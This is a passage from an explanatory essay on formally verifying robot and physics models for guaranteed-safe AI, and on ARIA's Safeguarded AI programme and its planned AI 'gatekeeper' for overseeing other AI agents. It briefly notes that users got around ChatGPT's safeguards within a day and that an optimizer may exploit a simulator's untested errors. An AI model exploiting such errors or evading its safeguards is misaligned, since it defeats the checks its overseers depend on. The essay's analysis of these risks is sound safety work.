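Measuring again works much better. If the robot measures its position to within 1 millimetre every tenth of a second, the uncertainty grows only to 1.6 millimetres before the next measurement. The proof must also cover the calculation that estimates the state from sensor readings. *Formal verification of tilt estimation using the Rocq prover* (2026) applies machine-checked theory of differential equations to one such calculation, which estimates a body's tilt.

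Measurements limit uncertainty about where the robot is, but feedback is needed to control where it goes. Suppose a robot drifts away from its balance point at 5 times its distance from it per second, and the controller pushes it back at 8 times the measured distance. With measurements accurate to 1 millimetre, the distance x changes at a rate of

5x − 8(x ± 1 mm) = −3x ± 8 mm per second

The robot therefore stays within 8/3 (about 2.7) millimetres of the balance point indefinitely if it starts there. The proof has to include the feedback, because a prediction that ignored it would still spread to 22 metres. The proof also has to include the motor's limit. If the motor can push the robot back at no more than 0.5 metres per second, the robot cannot recover from more than 10 centimetres away.

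Short predictions can sometimes support a permanent guarantee. The system that Immler studied is chaotic, so nobody can predict its state far ahead. But Tucker had divided a region into many small rectangles and shown that almost every path leaving the region returns to it. The exceptions approach a single point forever, and he handled the area around that point with separate mathematics. Each return satisfies the conditions for the next, so the same argument applies every time. A proof for a walking robot could similarly show that every stride ends in a state from which the next stride is safe.

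Guarantees about long-term averages are harder to give. Corless (2025), in *Numerical Methods for Chaotic ODE*, notes that simulations of chaotic systems usually get the statistics of long runs right, but explaining why is an open problem. A proof that a robot will rarely fall therefore needs a separate argument that its simulated fall rate is correct.

### Can anyone build an adequate model?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues for proofs largely because of the limits of testing. A test can find a failure but cannot show that none remains, and an adversary may be better at finding failures than the testers are. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A simulator's developers face the same problem with an optimizer, which may find errors that their tests missed.

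The paper also compares AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. This shows the value of good models, but it is weaker evidence for formal proof because engineers achieved most of the improvement with approximate calculations and wide safety margins.

Critics reply that proofs apply to symbols, and that nobody has adequate models of the physical systems that matter most. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* gives the example of proving that a piece of DNA is harmless, which the speaker calls "wildly past the state of the art". Such a proof would require understanding biology that scientists have barely explored. The objection is convincing for living bodies and societies.

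It is less convincing for machines that engineers design to be easy to verify. Suppose a robot arm 1.2 metres long is bolted to the floor, 2 metres from a fence. A model that lets the arm move in any way its length permits is enough to prove that the arm can't touch the fence. No error in the motors, friction or time step affects that proof. But the proof doesn't cover objects the arm might throw, or whether the arm does useful work. Proving each additional claim requires more physics, and so more assumptions that could be wrong.

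Another objection is that nobody can measure the starting state well enough. A proof about a robot with a few dozen joint angles and speeds can handle this by covering a range of starting states and relying on repeated measurement, but that approach fails for a human body, which has trillions of cells.

Critics also point out that a correct proof might describe a different machine from the one in use, because of a manufacturing defect or a secret modification. Ammann agrees that this problem is unsolved and suggests drawing on supply-chain security and related fields. Inspection and runtime monitoring can reduce the risk but cannot rule it out with mathematical certainty.

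The effort of writing proofs is becoming a weaker objection to formal verification. Qian and Platzer used an AI model to help implement their checkers, and AI systems have already produced machine-checked proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations. But writing proofs faster does not reveal a motor limit that everyone forgot. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

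The main public attempt to settle the question, a programme run by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has changed direction. ARIA originally planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific models and proofs to reduce the risks of other AI agents, and to use AI to help experts model complicated real-world systems. The programme has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, and began work in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

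Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, published the new plan in May 2026. It moves £18 million from training AI models to building tools for modelling and proof, and makes cybersecurity the first application. ARIA also cancelled a second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems, but existing projects will continue to their scheduled end. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

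ARIA attributes the change to unexpectedly fast progress in AI, not to any failure of physical modelling. The change therefore doesn't support the critics, though it delays evidence that could refute them. Cybersecurity is an easier test because the model can include a program's code exactly as written. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. This shows that verified code can keep attackers out, but it doesn't test a model of how the helicopter flies. The new plan still lists aircraft flight and robots working around people among possible later applications.

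| Error class | Required guarantee | Existing method | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration | The set contains every true path, for all allowed actions and at every moment | Taylor models, validated Runge-Kutta methods, verified solvers and checkers | Systems with dozens of variables; sets that grow too wide |
| Contact | The model keeps every permitted outcome, and always has at least one | Hybrid models, with ranges for rebound and friction | Automatic proofs for many simultaneous contacts |
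| Rounding and overflow | A bound on total rounding error, and proof that every value stays finite | Machine-checked analysis of floating-point programs | Large engines and parallel processors |
| Time steps and grids | A bound between computed points as well as at them | Enclosures of whole steps, slope bounds, proofs for grid solvers | Complicated shapes and three-dimensional fluids |
| Implementation bugs | The code matches the equations, or a trusted checker accepts each result | Program proofs in Coq, checkers in Lean | Complete physics engines |
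| Omitted limits, costs and forces | Reality stays within stated and tested assumptions | Measurement, wide margins, runtime monitors and independent backups | No proof can show that the list of assumptions is complete |
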